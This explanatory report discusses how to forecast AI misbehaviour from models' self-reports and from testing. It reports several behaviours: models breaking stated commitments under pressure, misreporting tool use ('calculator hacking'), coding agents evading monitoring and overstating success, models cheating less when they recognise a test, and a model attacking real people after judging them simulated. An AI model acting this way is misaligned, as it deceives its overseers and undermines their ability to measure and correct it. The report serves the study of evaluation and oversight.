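A mismatch could arise because a questionnaire and a game put a model in different states, or because different internal processes produce the two responses. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tried to distinguish these explanations by using activation steering to change the internal activity of four small open models. In this method, researchers record a model's activity, which is a long list of numbers, in two contrasting conditions, such as reading about a bold person and reading about a cautious one. They average the activity in each condition and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then add this direction to the model's activity while it answers a questionnaire or plays a game.

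If a single disposition governed what the model reports and what it does, the same addition should shift both. The researchers tested this with a questionnaire about risky activities, a general personality questionnaire that they scored for risk-taking, and two games in which the model turned over cards or inflated a balloon. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than that of random directions.

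Directions built from descriptions of personality shifted the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed how it played in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own decisions in a game changed how it played in all 16 tests, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on its answers. Only 7 per cent of the effect on play carried over from one game to the other, so these directions did not capture a general willingness to take risks.

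Explicit instructions to take or avoid risk produced directions that shifted both. But only 32 per cent of the directions' effect on play remained after the researchers removed incidental cues, such as words about larger quantities.

The directions that changed reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour, so steering a model along one barely moved it along the other. By combining the two with opposite signs, the researchers could make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. A developer who finds that a model's reports match its behaviour therefore cannot assume that the two have a common source, or that they will still match after further training. The evidence covers only single decisions about risk, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers could not test frontier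 models this way because steering requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not provide for those models.

### Conditions for agreement

Agreement is most likely when the question names the behaviour to be predicted, as the questions about donation advice and intentions did and the Big Five questions did not. But a specific question does not guarantee agreement. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose the description that best fitted their usual conduct on 23 aspects of everyday tasks. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. Predicting that each model does what most models do would be a harder baseline to beat, since models share many habits.

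The answers also have to vary. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a test in which three models professed a strong commitment to comply in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs. It notes that an operator who checked only the stated commitment would have passed every model. The statements were nearly right on average, but they could not distinguish the runs in which a model would break its commitment from those in which it would comply.

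The behaviour itself must also be stable. The honesty results held in a separate conversation, but the sycophancy results did not, because the models' sycophancy depended on what else was in the conversation. A model's preferences also predict its advice and refusals better than they predict the quality of its work.

Even when a question meets these conditions, a forecaster has to check it against the particular model's behaviour. When Kocielnik, Han and colleagues put the questions and tasks in the same conversation, the average correlation was +.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company.

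## Which survey corrections carry over to AI statements

A forecaster can correct people's stated intentions if five conditions hold. Somebody must have recorded what earlier respondents who gave the same answers went on to do, and conversion rates must stay stable from one period to the next. People's errors must be partly independent, so that many of them cancel. People must also have little reason to misreport, and the question must barely change what they do. Purchase surveys often meet these conditions closely enough for the corrections to work. AI models meet some of them better than people do and others much worse.

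### Asking one copy and observing another

The effect of a survey question on later behaviour is easier to measure in language models than in shoppers. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz could not find out what unsurveyed shoppers intended without surveying them, so they had to estimate those intentions from other facts. A language model normally starts each conversation afresh, so a researcher can ask one copy what it would do and give the task to another copy that never received the question. To measure the question's effect, the researcher can include it in half of the conversations and keep everything else the same.

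A researcher can also easily run the same model in the same situation thousands of times and compare its stated chance of an action with how often it takes that action. Juster's interviewers got only one outcome per household for each product, so he could check an answer of "3 in 10" only by pooling households that had given it.

These advantages depend on asking the question and giving the task in separate conversations. When both were in the same conversation, the question changed how models responded to social pressure. Training models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour.

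### What an honest "no" allows

Suppose a developer asks a model whether it would delete a customer's records without permission, and it answers "I would not". Even in Manski's best case, an honest no is consistent with any chance of deletion up to one half, which means anywhere from zero to about 5,000 deletions in 10,000 uses. A developer who needs to know whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 has to ask for a probability.

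A model's answers improve the forecast only if they vary between situations. In two of the nine evaluations by Blandfort and Pawar, models that saw only a description of the situation almost always denied the behaviour. Suppose a model answers 0 for each of 50 situations and misbehaves in 4 per cent of trials overall. The conversion rate for an answer of 0 is then 4 per cent, so the corrected forecast is 4 per cent in every situation. The developer could have calculated that from the trials alone.

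### What a clean record allows

Now suppose that the model says it would never break a certain rule, and it doesn't break it in 1,000 trials. If its true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> = 0.003.

The 95 per cent upper limit is therefore about 0.3 per cent, or 30 violations in 10,000 uses. To lower it to one violation in 10,000 uses, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a violation. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the same arithmetic for a larger sample. If a behaviour occurs in about 0.003 per cent of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one case.

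The limit is the same whatever the model said beforehand. The model's statement could justify a lower limit only if, in past records, models that made such statements broke the rule less often than other models.

The trials also limit violations only in uses that resemble them. If 1,000 of the 10,000 uses are of a kind that nobody tested, the trials limit violations to about 27 among the other 9,000, but any number of the 1,000 untested uses could be violations.

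### A thousand copies of one model

Averaging many people's answers works because some of their errors cancel, although pollsters' shared errors do not. Copies of a model all have the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* copies carry as much information about the average as

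*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of .5, this is 1,000 / 500.5, or about two.

| Correlation between copies | Independent cases in 1,000 copies | Independent cases in 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| .01 | 91 | 99 |
| .1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| .5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose a forecaster expects 10 per cent of 1,000 copies to break a rule. If the copies are independent, the actual share will typically be within about 1 point of that. With a correlation of .5 between copies, the typical error is 21 points, because usually few copies will break the rule but occasionally most will. Manski ruled out this kind of dependence by assuming there was no aggregate shock.

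The correlation of .5 is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on what the developer wants to predict. If the model and the situation stay fixed, the runs differ only by random sampling, and 1,000 runs count as 1,000 independent cases. The correlation matters when something untested affects every copy at once, such as a software update or a newly published way around the safeguards. If the 1,000 clean trials count as only two independent cases, the upper limit on the violation rate is 78 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. A developer with a fixed budget therefore learns more from testing many different situations than from repeating a few.

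### Forecasts checked against real use

Developers can observe what their models do after release, and OpenAI has used this to check its forecasts. In June 2026 it published a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new, unreleased model write the next response. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the same grader counted them in real conversations.

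For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Across three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was .91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any forecast that gets the common ones roughly right will have a high correlation.

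A harder test compares the forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not more accurate on average. It did better when rates changed more, and was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Purchase surveys similarly improve forecasts most when sales are changing.

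The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods covered a behaviour and its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times, and the usual tests did so 7 times.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from the period when it was in use. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the real service. Without these differences, the largest error would have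 been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering of the simulation might therefore remove much of the error.

Conversion rates may be less stable for AI models than for car buyers. A developer can replace a model within months, and the new one may misbehave in ways for which there is no earlier rate. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. A conversion rate can also go out of date before the model is replaced. Rates drifted while a single model was in use, and for the typical behaviour this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may have caused some of the drift.

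Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Few people used models that way in those years.

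Researchers can still measure how agents behave in use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. OpenAI reports that when it built tests from real incidents with long-running agents, improvement on the tests led to safer behaviour in use.

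All these checks require graders that can detect misbehaviour, and some kinds are hard to recognise without reading the model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in December 2026 that this kind of oversight is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. If graders miss more cases, the recorded rate of misbehaviour will fall even if models behave no better.

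None of these forecasts used the models' statements about themselves. To calculate a conversion rate for "I would not", developers would need to record what a series of models said before release and what each did afterwards. No one seems to have published such a record.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

A behaviour too rare to appear in testing may still appear among millions of uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such cases by measuring the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, instead of recording whether it did so in a single trial. Juster and Manski preferred probability questions for much the same reason, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how likely a behaviour is.

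The method extrapolates how the riskiest query's probability of producing the behaviour rises with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10<sup>6</sup> responses, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10<sup>3</sup>. The exponent has halved, from 6 to 3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 32 responses (10<sup>1.5</sup>), and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 6 (10<sup>0.75</sup>). A developer who collected a single response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

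Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

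The researchers also tested whether a company's instructions to a model might lead it to seek power or resist being shut down. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions and had the model answer multiple-choice questions under each. When no set in the small sample made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. The model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

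In both tests, the large sets of queries came from the same source as the small ones, so the results show only that the method can extrapolate to more queries of the same kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has a similar limit. It used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to reliably estimate the risk from the other 70 per cent. But the set consisted of 309 requests, each reworded 25 times, and was split at random, so virtually every request in the 70 per cent had a reworded version in the 30 per cent.

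### Models that recognise tests

Models understate their harmful behaviour, as people often do, but a forecaster can subtract this bias if it stays constant. Calibration is more seriously threatened when a model recognises a test, because this can distort its measured behaviour as well as its statement. A model that says it never cheats, and doesn't cheat when it recognises a test, will appear perfectly calibrated even if it cheats at other times.

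Models can usually tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations, without saying where they came from, and asked whether each was a test. It identified at least 98.9 per cent of the tests in every group and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Recent models often think about whether they are being tested while they work, although a model can be able to recognise a test without doing so. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release as part of its work for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

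Forecasters need to know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

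A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. In one task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the results very tentative.

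These figures can show how much test recognition might distort a forecast. Suppose a model cheats in 7 per cent of the cases it takes for tests and 34 per cent of the others. It recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real uses for tests. The measured and real rates of cheating are then

0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 34 = 7.3 per cent in tests,

0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 34 = 32.7 per cent in use.

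The real rate is 4.5 times the measured one. A forecaster who knew this could multiply by that factor, but with Fable 5.1's figures the factor would be only about 1.07, so a correction that worked for one version would fail badly for the next.

The error can also go the other way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour. But since all six models did worse in the tests, a forecaster cannot assume that models behave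 better in tests than in use, just as a pollster cannot assume that polls always lean the same way.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anyone who took that answer as a sign of restraint would have been wrong, although it was not a prediction of the model's own conduct.

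XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because better training should also improve behaviour in use, whereas the effect of awareness may disappear when a model doesn't think it is being tested.

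More realistic tests reduce the problem. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. Agentic tasks are harder to imitate because the model's tools have to appear to work. When the researchers had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when they also gave the simulator the original conversation, the code and examples of past responses. A more capable model might still detect differences that this judge missed.

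### Actions that no one can observe in advance

Calculating a conversion rate requires records of whether the action followed the statement. For an irreversible action, such as destroying a company's only backups, no one can collect these records safely, because testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Researchers can stage the situation with worthless files, but then the action is harmless, and the model may detect this.

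Among models that say they would not destroy the backups, let *t* be the rate at which they do so in staged tests, and *u* the rate when the backups are real. Staged tests measure only *t*. If *t* is 0.1 per cent, *u* could be zero because the models take more care when the damage is real. It could also be 0.1 per cent, or 50 per cent if the models behave well only in tests. More staged tests would make the estimate of *t* more precise, but they would not rule out any of these values of *u*.

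To estimate the rate in use, *u*, from the rate in tests, *t*, the forecaster could assume that the model behaves the same way in staged and real situations, so that *u* = *t*. A weaker assumption is that *u* is at most *k* times *t*, where *k* comes from behaviours whose rates are known both in tests and in use. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. If 1,000 trials with no misbehaviour put the upper limit on *t* at 0.3 per cent, a *k* of 21 would put the limit on *u* at 6.3 per cent, or 630 cases in 10,000 opportunities. This calculation still assumes that destroying backups resembles the misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations from which the factor of 21 comes.

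Companies launching a new product also have to borrow conversion rates from similar products. The borrowed rates may be wrong, but the company finds out within months and can correct its forecast. The industry has also seen many launches, so it has some idea of which products are similar. If an AI's action is irreversible, the first evidence that the forecast was wrong may be the disaster itself. False advertising lawsuits are a closer parallel, because no one can ever check the expert's estimate against purchases.

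Researchers could test the assumption by staging versions of the same situation in which the model has reason to believe that the damage would last a minute, a day or for ever. If the model misbehaved at the same rate in all of them, permanence would seem to matter little to its choice, which would make the assumption more plausible. But the result would apply to real backups only if the model had believed that the staged ones were real.
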